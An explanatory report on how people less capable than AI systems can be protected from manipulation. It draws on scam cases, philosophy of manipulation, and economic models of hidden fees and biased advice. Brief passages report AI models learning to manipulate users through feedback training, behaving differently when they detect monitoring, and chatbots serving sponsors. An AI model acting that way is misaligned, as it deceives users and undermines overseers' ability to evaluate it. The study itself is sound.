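# Protecting less capable people from manipulation by more capable AI systems

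## The capability gap and the three kinds of protection

People routinely deal with others who know more than they do. A patient relies on a surgeon, and a borrower signs a contract that the bank's lawyers wrote. A capability gap is a difference in knowledge, reasoning or persuasive skill between two parties who deal with each other. AI systems have begun to be the more capable party. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that place sponsored content in chatbot conversations or use AI sales agents on their websites. This report covers what could protect people who are far less capable than the AI systems they deal with.

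### One loss, step by step

Kyle Holder, a 73-year-old American, had worked as an occupational therapist until an injury left her unable to do the job. Around Christmas 2024, a stranger on WhatsApp offered to coach her in cryptocurrency investing, and in under three months she sent away almost $300,000, her life savings. CBS News' *AI is fueling a massive surge in crypto fraud schemes* says the scammers used AI, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Harry Chavis, the tax investigator in charge, thought it likely that they had used tools that write scripts for a particular victim. It is not known whether a person or a program wrote the messages. This matters little for protection, because a fluent AI system could take all the same steps.

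A messaging company might have blocked the first contact, and Chavis advises people to verify a sender before they respond. Verification is harder when the pitch uses a familiar face. Foran (2026) reported in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* that an 86-year-old woman put over $900,000 into a fake platform in a scam that used an AI deepfake of Canada's prime minister.

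The stranger, who called herself Niamh, then befriended Holder. She said she was a single parent too, and asked how Holder had slept and whether her funds had arrived. After a small first transfer, thousands of dollars appeared in Holder's crypto wallet. Someone with experience of these schemes could have told her not to trust the balance until the money was back in her bank account. Two months in, Holder did ask for reassurance, but she asked Niamh, writing, "Please assure me this is not a scam."

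A bank can still intervene when the money leaves. IBTimes UK's *There Is No More Retirement* describes Tom, a 77-year-old Californian who lost $177,000 to an investment scam. AI is not known to have been involved. Tom's monthly banking activity jumped from two or three thousand dollars to tens of thousands. He says a teller asked about it once, in passing, and let it go when he said the payment was for supplies. When his partner tried to send him money for the same investment, the branch manager at her credit union called her in for a long talk.

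After Holder sent the payment, little could bring her money back. Investigators followed it from 14 wallets into five and on to an exchange, where the criminals cashed out more than $5 million from her and other victims, but they have not identified anyone. Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with little money, now pays for her place in an assisted living facility. Niamh could talk her out of her savings but not her future claim on Medicaid, because she had no way to transfer it.

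### Manipulation, exploitation and bad luck

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, against their interests or without their informed consent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes honest persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the listener's own scrutiny. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises concealed aims, as when a system claims to help but is trying to upsell. An AI salesman that discloses its commission on a fund before setting out the fees and past returns is using persuasion. On this account, it would be manipulating the customer if it gave the same true figures while posing as a disinterested friend, even though it told no lie about the fund.

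Ordinary bad luck involves neither. If Holder had bought a well-explained share fund and the market had fallen, she would have lost money on a risk she understood. The test is how she came to choose. The outcome alone cannot settle it, because a manipulated buyer may still make a profit.

Exploitation is profiting from another party's mistakes or weak position at that party's expense. A capability gap alone is not exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that nobody condemns a chess player for using a weakness in the opponent's defence. Whether a deal is at someone's expense depends on the baseline, as a case the entry retells from John Locke shows. A merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. The captain is better off than he would be without an anchor but 4,900 pounds worse off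 than at the market price. Locke thought the sale unjust, but he did not object to a merchant who charged everyone more for corn in a town near famine, because that price followed general supply and demand rather than one buyer's desperation. The anchor case is the more useful model for everyday commerce, where a customer may get something of real value and still pay far too much. It also suggests that a seller able to read each buyer's need from a conversation could exploit buyers by charging the neediest more.

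Philosophers have not agreed on where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, groups most accounts into three families:

- Manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, for instance by staying hidden. Nagging and guilt trips are a difficulty for the "hidden" version, since the target notices them perfectly well.
- Manipulation tricks people into a faulty belief, emotion or reason. This leaves out plain peer pressure, which need not plant any falsehood.
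- Manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. Few of its proponents claim that this covers every case.

Niamh did all of these things. She hid her purpose, feigned a friendship, and late in the exchange turned to intimidation: "You have made a fatal mistake." People disagree more about milder cases. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon has to mention one of the two first.

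Many accounts of manipulation require an intent to manipulate, which makes them hard to apply to AI. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to judge influence that no identifiable human intention explains. Bengio and colleagues report that current methods of training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, so a sales system could pick up Niamh's tactics because they work, without anyone having asked for them. That system would still count as manipulative on Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, because he sees manipulators as negligent, not caring whether their method shows the target any good reasons. A law that required proof of intent to deceive probably would not cover it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against the worst forms of manipulation.

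### Capability depends on the situation

A capability gap depends on who the two parties are, the subject and the moment. Old age, little schooling, illness, a foreign language, distress and lack of time can each widen it, and most of these come and go. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues against relying only on lists of vulnerable groups to decide whom to protect. Someone may become vulnerable within a few months, after a diagnosis or a divorce. A person may also be good at resisting false claims but very vulnerable to a false attachment.

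Tom fits this description. He did legitimate business online with India and Poland, so the proposal did not alarm him. Another example is a 68-year-old retiree whom Stomp's *‘My retirement savings, it’s all gone’* calls James. He had once wondered how anyone fell for scams. Then a woman he had met on TikTok persuaded him to invest in "AI robots", and her associates gave him three days to find another $50,000. He said afterwards that under that kind of deadline, "you won't be able to think clearly."

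Age is also a poor measure of the gap. Americans aged 60 and over bore $7.7 billion of the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that the FBI recorded for 2025, but Scripps News' *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse* notes that criminals target older people partly because they have more savings to take. Xu and colleagues add that a label can stigmatise the people it covers and give others an excuse to overrule them, while someone in trouble who fits no category gets no protection. They still keep group membership as one signal among several, and they think it indispensable for children, because harm to a child's expectations of relationships often leaves no trace in the conversation.

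### Adviser, institution, entitlement

Three kinds of protection could have stopped Holder's loss. An adviser narrows the capability gap by helping the weaker party, an institution restrains the stronger party, and a protected entitlement limits how much the weaker party can lose.

**An adviser supplies the missing skill.** For example, a friend who knows engines might come along to look at a used car. This works only if the friend is loyal, and a buyer who cannot judge the car may not be able to judge the friend either. Niamh offered herself as such a guide, with a "customer service team" for a second opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes how societies normally deal with this problem. People seldom check an expert's claims themselves, and their trust is justified as long as somebody in the network can evaluate the expert's performance,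 notice serious deviations and impose consequences. The person being advised must also listen. James's request for a loan made his son suspicious, and the two of them went to the police. James then kept talking to the swindlers and paid them again, hoping to recover what he had lost.

**An institution restrains the stronger party.** Drivers do not measure the petrol they buy, because an inspector tests the pump and can fine the station. The driver needs no skill, which makes this kind of protection attractive where the capability gap is wide. But it needs a competent enforcer who can reach the offender, and Chavis's agents could not reach people who, in his words, "could be anywhere in the world." It also burdens people who were in no danger. The credit union that questioned Tom's partner says that some customers feel interrogated and object that the money is theirs. Bengio and colleagues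 likewise expect that rules limiting manipulation by AI will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

**A protected entitlement limits the loss even when persuasion succeeds.** It is income, property or a right that its holder cannot sell, pledge or give up, or can give up only after a check. For example, if the law forbids pensioners to sign their state pension over to a lender, next month's payment arrives however bad the contract they signed this month. This protection works without a definition of manipulation or proof that it took place. But someone must hold the entitlement, pay it out and decide on exceptions, so the protection depends on a trustworthy guardian. The guardian may be stingy or corrupt, or may be manipulated too. The entitlement also secures only a minimum, so a holder who loses everything else may end up sharing a small room,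 with nothing to leave her children.

### From some people to everyone

If AI systems come to outstrip all human negotiators, the professor of finance will be roughly as outmatched by them as Holder was by Niamh. Profit from another party's mistakes depends on the gap between the two parties, not on how clever the weaker one is by human standards. This is why we should study how less sophisticated people fare today. Markets, courts and welfare states have long dealt with wide gaps between humans, and their history provides evidence about which protections held.

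The analogy may fail in three ways. First, the gap may be larger, or different in kind. Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, distinguishes ordinary asymmetric information, where one side knows more facts but both describe the world in the same terms, from what he calls asymmetric understanding, where one side can anticipate the other's responses while the other systematically misreads the first. His example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. The asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out the move's logic, but a customer who understands a contract only after signing it benefits much less from understanding it.

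Less sophisticated people are protected today by humans who can follow what the seller is doing, and who write the rules, judge the advisers and hear the complaints. If nobody can follow the seller, nobody can do those jobs effectively. Brunnermeier offers the scenario as speculation, but thinks it prudent to prepare for it, and he expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the dangers. He also notes that doctors used aspirin safely for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked, because its effects were stable and measurable. Regulators could likewise judge an AI seller by what happens to its customers. But an AI seller, unlike aspirin, might adapt to being examined. In deliberately constructed tests, some AI models have behaved differently when they detected signs of monitoring.

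The second difference is that AI is cheap to copy. Whoever wrote as Niamh had to give Holder attention for two months, and that labour limits how many victims a human swindler can court. A program can hold any number of such conversations at once. *The Ethics of Generative AI* adopts the word "hypersuasion" for overpowering influence that is cheap to deploy at scale, and Scripps News cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that the cost of running a scam will fall by 90% within two years. That is only a forecast, and writing the text is only part of the cost of fraud. Bengio and colleagues observe that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

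The analogy may be too pessimistic, because cheap copying also helps the defence. Holder could not have afforded a financial expert to read every message from Niamh, but a software adviser could do it for very little. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those people wrote themselves. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as bargaining or buying as well as answering questions, might go further and deal with the seller in the customer's place. Unassisted people, who have no AI agent or adviser of their own, would then carry most of the risk. Everyone else would still face the question about the friend who knows engines, because a capable adviser is worth having only if it is loyal, and a chatbot that carries sponsored content also serves its sponsors.

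### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance whether competition between sellers would wipe out the profit from customers' mistakes, but not how often those assumptions hold. Records of prices, complaints and losses show that a harm occurs and who bears it, but they are incomplete because victims such as Tom are ashamed and stay anonymous or silent. They also rarely isolate a cause. The stories of Tom's teller and his partner's branch manager are two anecdotes, and too much else differed between them. A natural experiment comes closer to isolating a cause. It uses a change in law or circumstance that researchers did not assign, such as a new limit on fees in one state but not its neighbour, to estimate an effect when real money is at stake. However, most such changes so far concerned human sellers, and each estimate applies to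 one rule in one place. Controlled experiments, in which researchers assign people at random to, say, an honest or a manipulative chatbot, give the clearest evidence of cause, but researchers cannot ethically ruin anybody, so the stakes stay low. Bengio and colleagues, whose review found AI at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in such settings, warn that outside the laboratory people have more to lose from being wrong and may hear competing views, though Holder, who had a great deal to lose, heard only Niamh's view for two months.

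## Models of markets where some customers are naive

Most sellers who understand a deal better than their customers sell something real, on terms that some buyers misread. People who think such buyers need no special protection usually argue that competition protects them, because if one bank hides a charge, another can expose it and take its customers. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows when this argument fails.

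Their model has two kinds of customer. A naive customer chooses a seller without foreseeing a charge or their own later behaviour, and a sophisticated customer foresees both. The charge is a contingent fee, such as a bank's penalty for letting a balance drop below a minimum. It is not part of the headline price, and customers owe it only if they do, or fail to do, something. If every customer were sophisticated, hiding the fee would be pointless, because buyers would assume that any price missing from the advertisement was high. But many buyers don't assume this. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of ink-jet printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the machine, even though the cartridges cost ten times more than the printer over its life.

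### Why an honest rival wins nobody

Suppose that serving a customer costs any seller 80. The contract contains a hidden fee of 20, which costs the seller nothing to impose. Half the customers are naive and pay it. The other half avoid it, at the price of some effort that is worth 5 to them. Competition drives profit to zero, so the headline price and the average fee income must together equal the cost:

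headline price = 80 − (0.5 × 20) = 70

Naive customers pay 90, while sophisticated customers pay 70 and go to trouble equivalent to another 5. Each seller makes 10 on every naive customer and loses 10 on every sophisticated one. This is a cross-subsidy, in which one group's overpayment lowers the price for another. Sellers would like to lose their sophisticated customers, but they can't do so by raising the headline price because naive customers compare only that price and would leave too.

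Now an honest rival enters, charging 80 with no fee. Naive customers compare 80 with the old seller's 70 and stay with the old seller. So the rival pays for advertisements that explain the fee. A customer who understands one becomes sophisticated, and can now stay with the old seller, avoid the fee and get the same service for 75. The advertisement has saved the customer 15 but brought the rival no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It holds in their model even if advertising is free.

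The condition for fee contracts to survive follows from comparing the two offers as an informed customer sees them. Write *c* for the cost of service, *F* for the fee, *e* for the effort of avoiding it and α for the naive share. The informed customer bears *c* − α*F* + *e* at the fee seller and *c* at the honest one. The fee seller is the better deal as long as

α*F* > *e*, or equivalently α > *e*/*F*

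In the example, *e*/*F* is 5/20, so fee contracts can survive as long as more than a quarter of customers are naive. For part of the range above that threshold, Gabaix and Laibson find that an equilibrium with open pricing is also possible.

Sellers earn no extra profit from the fee in this market, because competition makes them pass the revenue on to customers through lower headline prices. A regulator would therefore find no sign of exploitation in their accounts. Naive customers overpay by 10 each, and that money goes to sophisticated customers, who lose half of the benefit through the effort of avoiding the fee.

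The argument assumes that a customer who learns about one seller's fee will watch for it everywhere. If customers concluded only that the advertiser had raised an unpleasant subject, disclosing the fee would be even less profitable. It would also be less profitable if some buyers who learned the full cost would not buy from anyone, as when a company advertises the true lifetime cost of printing and some people decide not to buy a printer.

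### Helping some can hurt the rest

If two in five of the naive customers are given an assistant, so that they foresee the fee and avoid it, the naive share falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the average fee income per customer falls from 10 to 6. Sellers must then raise the headline price to 74 to break even. The remaining naive customers now pay 94, 4 more than before, although they have done nothing differently.

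The customers who were already sophisticated also lose 4, because their subsidy has shrunk. Only the newly assisted customers gain. Their burden falls from 90 to 79 if they still have to make the effort themselves. If the assistant cancels the fee without any effort from them, it falls to 74, and the change is purely a transfer, because of every 100 customers, 20 gain 16 each and 80 lose 4 each.

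| Naive share | Headline price | Fee | Naive customers pay | Sophisticated customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 20 | 90 | 75 |
| 30% | 74 | 20 | 94 | 79 |
| 26% | 74.80 | 20 | 94.80 | 79.80 |
| Below 25% | 75 | 5 | 80 | 80 |

The table assumes that everyone who avoids the fee spends 5 in effort. In the last row, an honest rival can win customers, so sellers advertise the fee and cut it to 5, where avoiding it is no longer worth the effort, and everyone pays 80. The harm to unassisted people therefore grows as help spreads, then disappears all at once. Helping two in five of the naive customers makes the rest worse off, but helping slightly more than half would end the harm to all of them.

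Better assistants might prevent that good outcome. The threshold is the effort of avoiding the fee divided by the fee, so it falls as avoidance gets easier. If anyone who learned of the fee could have a program cancel it without any effort, the threshold would be zero, and an honest rival could never win customers by teaching them about the fee. If one customer in ten were still naive, the headline price would be 78 and the naive customer would pay 98 in total.

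If AI advisers help their users avoid a fee, giving them to people one at a time could raise the headline price for everyone else, an effect called cross-subsidy. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) states that the break-even headline price must rise by the fee margin times the share of customers who adopt. This prediction assumes that sellers keep the fee unchanged. They might cut it instead, which would help unassisted people, and Huang and Xiao detected no burden on this group in a simulated car-rental market.

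An AI assistant can also hurt the person who uses it, even if it is honest. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who give too much weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, stands out between the two products they compare. Before using an assistant, a shopper compared a premium product with a cheap one and bought the premium one. The assistant accurately ranks products by their value to her, and shows her the premium product beside a middling one. The premium product is still the best for her, and its price has even fallen, but the extra money now looks large for the small gain in quality. She buys the middling one and loses more in quality than she saves. Shoppers as a group still gain in this case. An AI agent that chose the product itself would avoid the mistake, but in some markets it would also let sellers charge more.

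### What can protect the naive

In the same model, a large share of sophisticated customers is enough by itself to stop exploitation, as the last row of the table shows. The case for relying on competition is sound on this point, because if most buyers read the contract, the few who do not can free-ride on them.

A cap on the fee can reduce what naive customers pay or, if it is low enough, bring back open pricing. In the original example, a cap of 12 leaves the fee contract in place, because the threshold of 5/12 is still below the naive share of one half. The headline price rises to 74, but the naive pay 86 in total instead of 90. A cap of 8 raises the threshold to 5/8, which is above the naive share, so open pricing returns and everyone pays 80. Lawmakers can therefore make a fee unprofitable to hide without abolishing it. Gabaix and Laibson mention Singapore's limit on what hotels may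 add to the price of phone calls, but they think limits on mark-ups often backfire. Their model gives little support for that worry, since it leaves out the ways in which sellers might evade a cap or stop offering a useful service. Another common objection is that sellers will move the lost fee into the headline price. Huang and Xiao, reviewing the evidence, report that banned fees have moved only partly into visible prices.

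Repeat purchases help because people learn. Suppose the fee comes up four times during the life of an account, and a naive customer pays it once and avoids it afterwards. The seller collects 20 from that customer, while a sophisticated customer spends 5 of effort four times, which is also 20. The fee then survives only if α × 20 > 20, which is impossible for any naive share α. If naive customers pay twice before they learn, the threshold is one half. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of bank customers whose fees declined the longer they held their accounts.

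Learning has its own limits, because new customers arrive who have never encountered the fee, old ones forget it, and sellers invent new charges. Gabaix and Laibson expect a typical fee to start out hidden and high, then become visible and fall over time. If AI let sellers design new charges faster than customers could learn about the old ones, the share of naive customers might never fall. Learning also can't protect people such as Holder, who lose everything the first time.

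A seller who cares about its reputation may give up the fee voluntarily. Gabaix and Laibson report a suggestion by Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff that some companies with high add-on prices would earn more in the long run from low add-on prices and a good reputation. That seems plausible for a hotel chain whose guests notice the bill and come back, but much less so when customers never discover that they overpaid.

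Outside educators, such as consumer magazines, can also reduce the share of naive customers, since they do not depend on winning the customer's business. But non-profit magazines may be short of money, and Gabaix and Laibson observe that personal finance magazines tend to recommend actively managed portfolios, which give readers a reason to keep buying the magazine. The curse of debiasing also applies to fund companies, because one that persuaded an investor that picking stocks does not work would probably lose the investor to a cheap index fund.

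### When the seller knows who is naive

A large share of sophisticated customers protects naive ones only while everyone gets the same contract. If only 20 of a market's 100 customers are naive, open pricing prevails and everyone pays 80. But if sellers buy data that flags 30 customers as gullible, and half of those flagged are naive, a fee contract can survive within the flagged group. The 15 naive customers in that group then pay 90, and the 15 sophisticated customers flagged by mistake pay 75. The other 70 customers still pay 80.

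Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, studied the use of any information about how likely a customer is to be naive when designing an offer. They found that this practice never makes everyone better off. Who loses depends on competition and on how the exploitation affects the product.

Perfect identification can leave naive customers better off. If every seller in the original market could recognise them with certainty, and all competed for them, the headline price offered to them would fall to 60. With the fee they would pay 80, which is 10 less than when they were subsidising sophisticated customers. Sophisticated customers would also pay 80, with no fee to avoid. This result depends on rivals having the same data. If only one seller could recognise naive customers, it could match the market's headline price of 70, serve only them and make a profit of 10 on each.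 The result also depends on the fee staying at 20, and a seller who is sure that a customer is naive often has reason to raise it.

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's bank example, both naive and sophisticated customers are worse off when banks can tell them apart. All customers find some overdrafts useful, but naive customers also overdraw an extra $2 by mistake, for instance by mistiming a bill, and do not expect to. With a higher overdraft fee, the bank earns more from these mistakes, but customers give up more of the overdrafts they would have found useful. When half the customers are naive and everyone gets the same contract, competing banks charge $1 per dollar overdrawn and pay each customer $2 for opening an account. Sophisticated customers end up with a benefit worth $5.50 and naive customers with $3.50. Once banks can tell them apart, they double the overdraft fee for naive customers and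 abolish it for sophisticated ones, who also lose the $2 payment. The benefit falls to $5 for sophisticated customers and $3 for naive ones, and the banks still make no profit.

A bank could instead learn which customers value overdrafts most. Those customers would pay for them up front, so a monopoly bank can charge them a higher account fee and let them overdraw freely, without deterring any useful overdrafts. A customer who overdraws by mistake will not pay up front for something he does not expect to do, so the bank can only get his money through a fee that surprises him. Competition does not help, because customers compare banks on the prices they see, which do not include the surprise fee.

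Some exploitative contracts disclose every price and rely on customers misjudging themselves. Heidhues and Kőszegi's main example, which builds on their earlier work, is a loan to someone who overestimates their future self-control. Suppose that when repayment is due, a borrower will count a dollar due later as only 80 cents, but today expects to count it as 90. The lender charges 25% interest for late repayment. The borrower plans to pay on time, expecting that paying $1.25 later would feel like paying $1.13 (0.9 × 1.25), which is worse than paying $1 on time. When repayment is due, paying later feels the same as paying $1 now (0.8 × 1.25). The model assumes that an indifferent borrower delays, and in practice a slightly lower rate would produce the same delay. The borrower understood the interest rate, so stating it more clearly would not have helped.

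Lenders then compete for the interest that borrowers do not expect to pay. They hand part of it back as perks such as airline miles, and they lend too much, because a bigger loan earns more unexpected interest. If half the borrowers in the example are naive, lenders keep lending until the last dollar borrowed is worth only 87.5 cents to the borrower. If lenders can identify the naive borrowers, they lend to them until the last dollar is worth only 75 cents. They also stop lending too much to sophisticated borrowers, but under assumptions about borrowers that Heidhues and Kőszegi consider well supported, this gain is smaller than the added loss from lending even more to naive ones.

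The results differ in other markets. With mobile phone plans that charge for extra minutes, the total outcome is best when sellers can identify naive customers perfectly, because they then stop setting traps that only make careful customers waste effort. A car dealer who sells useless rust-proofing offers it to everyone anyway, so information about naivety doesn't change the total outcome. Heidhues and Kőszegi concede that there was little direct evidence of sellers discriminating by naivety when they wrote, but they thought sellers probably did.

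The legal scholars Bar-Gill and Sunstein similarly argue in *Algorithmic Harm* (2025) that pricing algorithms will mostly help informed, unbiased buyers get what they want, but can seriously harm buyers who lack information or are too optimistic. Bar-Gill told Harvard Magazine in *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024) that charging people more because they are richer or like the product more can be reasonable, since it lets a seller offer others a lower price. He considered it much worse to charge people more because they are more biased.

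A gadget that costs almost nothing to make is worth 50 to each of two buyers, but one of them wrongly believes it is worth 80. A seller who must set a single price earns 100 by selling to both at 50, but only 80 by selling to one at 80. The seller therefore charges 50, so the other buyer's presence protects the mistaken one. A seller who can tell how much each buyer will pay, perhaps from purchase records or a conversation with an AI salesman, charges them 50 and 80, and the mistaken buyer pays 30 more than the gadget is worth to them.

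### When the seller knows which products deceive

A platform does not need to set a special price for anyone if it can choose which products they see. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time, at a price it chooses. Each product is either good and never disappoints, or bad and eventually does. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive feature hides their flaws for a while. The paper gives the example of mobile games with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins, which later make money by selling players extras.

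The user in this model knows that glossy products exist and updates her beliefs correctly from experience. Suppose half of all products are good and half of the bad ones are glossy. If the gloss lasted indefinitely and she had used a product for a long time without disappointment, she would conclude that it is good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. This is correct if the product reached her by chance.

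But the platform has learned which products are glossy by watching similar people use them, so it can deliberately pick a glossy one for her. That product is certainly bad, yet every week without a disappointment makes her willing to pay more for it. Her only mistake is not realising that the platform knows which products are glossy.

Whether users are harmed depends on how long a product's gloss, which makes it look better than it is, lasts. If the gloss wears off quickly, deceiving users earns little, so the platform does better by using its knowledge to steer them towards good products, and both sides gain from AI. If the gloss lasts, the platform profits from showing users glossy products, and they are worse off than before the platform had the data. A larger catalogue makes this worse because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from, contrary to the usual assumption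 that more choice protects buyers. Brookings' *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* treats cases where users discover and correct their misunderstanding as equivalent to short-lived gloss. The danger is therefore greatest for purchases whose quality takes years to show, such as pensions.

The model assumes that the platform knows each product's initial gloss perfectly but has no direct data on quality. Acemoglu and colleagues say their main results survive when they relax these assumptions. The results depend much more on the assumption that the user draws no conclusions from what the platform offers her. In a footnote, they consider a user who treats any offer other than the product she already thought best as a sign of manipulation, which leaves the platform unable to use its extra knowledge. This distrust protects her even if she cannot spot glossy products, but she also rejects good advice,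 which would have been valuable whenever gloss was short-lived.

Bar-Gill and Sunstein would rather reduce the ignorance itself. In an article with the computer scientist Inbal Talgam-Cohen, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (2023), they argue that algorithms strengthen the case for well-designed disclosure rules. Gabaix and Laibson are less hopeful about disclosure. A printer company could print the cost of ink per page on the box, but a bank account gives access to thousands of services with fees, and no single number sums them up. Ordinary disclosure would also fail to solve the problem in the platform model, where the user needs to know what the platform has learned about people like her. A ban on personalised offers would avoid this difficulty, but Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026), replying to critics of *Algorithmic Harm*, acknowledge that a ban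 has drawbacks too, because data that reveals a buyer's mistakes can also reveal what the buyer needs.

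## Models of relying on an adviser who knows more

A client can believe some of what an adviser tells her even if his goals differ slightly from hers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a careful client can learn from such an adviser. In the paper's model, the adviser can say anything without penalty and the client cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

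### What a small bias does to advice

Suppose a saver must decide what fraction of her money to put into stocks. As far as she knows, the best fraction for her is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Her adviser knows the number, but he earns more when she buys more stocks, so he wants her to choose a fraction 0.1 higher. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the fraction that is best for that person.

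Without an adviser, she does best to choose 0.5. Her mean squared error is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

A credulous client does whatever the adviser recommends. If the right fraction is 0.5, the adviser recommends 0.6 and the client chooses 0.6. She always ends up 0.1 too high, which is a squared error of 0.01.

A client who knows about the bias could subtract 0.1 from whatever the adviser recommends, but he would expect that and add 0.2. If she subtracted 0.2, he would add 0.3. The same happens with any fixed correction, so no exact recommendation is credible. Crawford and Sobel show that he can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

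With a bias of 0.1 there are at most two ranges, "low" and "high", and she responds to each by choosing its midpoint. Write *x* for the cut-off between them. The adviser has no reason to lie only if he is indifferent between the two reports when the truth is exactly *x*. The fraction he wants in that case, *x* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between her two possible choices:

*x* + 0.1 = ½ × [*x*/2 + (*x* + 1)/2] = *x*/2 + 0.25, so *x* = 0.3

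She learns only whether the right fraction is below or above 0.3, and chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A cut-off of 0.5 would not work. If the right fraction were 0.45, he would want her to choose 0.55. She would choose 0.25 on hearing "low" and 0.75 on hearing "high", and 0.75 is closer to what he wants, so he would lie. With the cut-off at 0.3, her mean squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. That is much smaller than with no adviser, but about three times as large as if she believed him.

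| Adviser's bias | Credulous client's error | Wary client's error | Error with no adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Trusting the adviser helps the credulous client while the bias is small. Once the bias exceeds about 0.29 (the square root of 1/12), she would be better off with no adviser, and her losses keep growing as the bias increases. The wary client learns nothing once the bias reaches 0.25, but she never does worse than she would alone. These figures assume the adviser can recommend more than 1; if not, the credulous client's threshold rises to about 0.33. A less capable client may have no way to find out how large the bias is, and so whether trusting the adviser helps her.

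A client who believes everything her adviser says gets the same result as one who lets the adviser decide. An AI agent with a small bias could therefore serve its user better than an AI adviser whose advice she second-guesses. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) gives another reason to delegate. When the expert only advises, the two can always get stuck in an outcome where the expert recommends at random and the client ignores the recommendations, and neither can fix this alone. Delegation avoids that risk, but the client can no longer protect herself against a large bias by being wary of the advice.

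*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which human advisers revealed more than the theory predicts, while the people they advised sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little.

### When only some clients are credulous

An adviser who addresses many people at once, as in a brochure, may not know who will believe him. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that when some listeners may be naive, the adviser uses inflated language and the resulting action is biased. However, he also conveys more precise information than he would if all listeners were wary.

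Suppose that half the savers in the example are credulous, and that the adviser can recommend fractions above 1. He still wants choices to be 0.1 too high on average. The wary half correct for any exaggeration, so he adds 0.2 to every recommendation to push the credulous half 0.2 too high. Wary savers subtract the 0.2 and make no error. They can rely on him not to add more, because that would push the credulous savers' choices higher than he wants. The credulous savers are left with a squared error of 0.04, four times what it would be if all savers were credulous.

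If only a quarter of people are credulous, the adviser adds 0.4. The credulous people's squared error is then 0.16, nearly twice what it would be with no adviser. So teaching some people to discount advice can harm those who do not learn, much as helping some customers avoid a hidden fee raises the price for the rest. A chatbot that talks to each person privately might reverse this. If it could tell who was credulous, it would need to add only 0.1 for them, and the wary would go back to learning "low" or "high".

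### Where the bias comes from, and whether time cures it

Commissions can bias an adviser. In a simple example, one fund suits half of all savers and another, fund B, suits the rest. The right fund is worth 100 to a saver and the wrong one is worth nothing. The adviser knows which fund suits each saver, and recommending the wrong one costs him 10 in complaints and lost business. If the provider of fund B pays him a commission of 15 and the other provider pays nothing, he recommends B to everybody.

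B's provider gains from paying this commission only if savers are naive. With honest advice, half of the savers buy B at a price of up to 100, so the provider earns up to 50 per saver in the market. If savers are wary and know about the commission, they will pay at most 50 for a fund that suits them half the time, so biased advice earns the provider at most 35 per saver after the commission. If they naively believe that B suits them, they will pay 100, and the provider keeps 85. Disclosing the commission therefore helps only if savers realize from it that the advice is biased.

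A saver could instead pay an independent adviser a fee. But someone who thinks the free adviser is just as good has no reason to pay, so honest advisers have the same difficulty attracting naive customers as firms with honest prices. Banning commissions removes the temptation to recommend products for the commission they bring, but it may also give advisers less reason to find out what suits each client.

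An adviser who deals with the same client repeatedly has a reputation to lose, but this disciplines him less than one might hope. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a client who depends on the same expert indefinitely and has no other source. The client could threaten to stop listening after a lie, but doing so would deprive him of the expert's knowledge, so both have a reason to reconcile. When the threat has to survive such renegotiation, the client always falls short of the best outcome that repetition could otherwise support.

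### Rival advisers

Competition between advisers can protect even a client who never asks what they are leaving out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the client's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. They assume that an adviser can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

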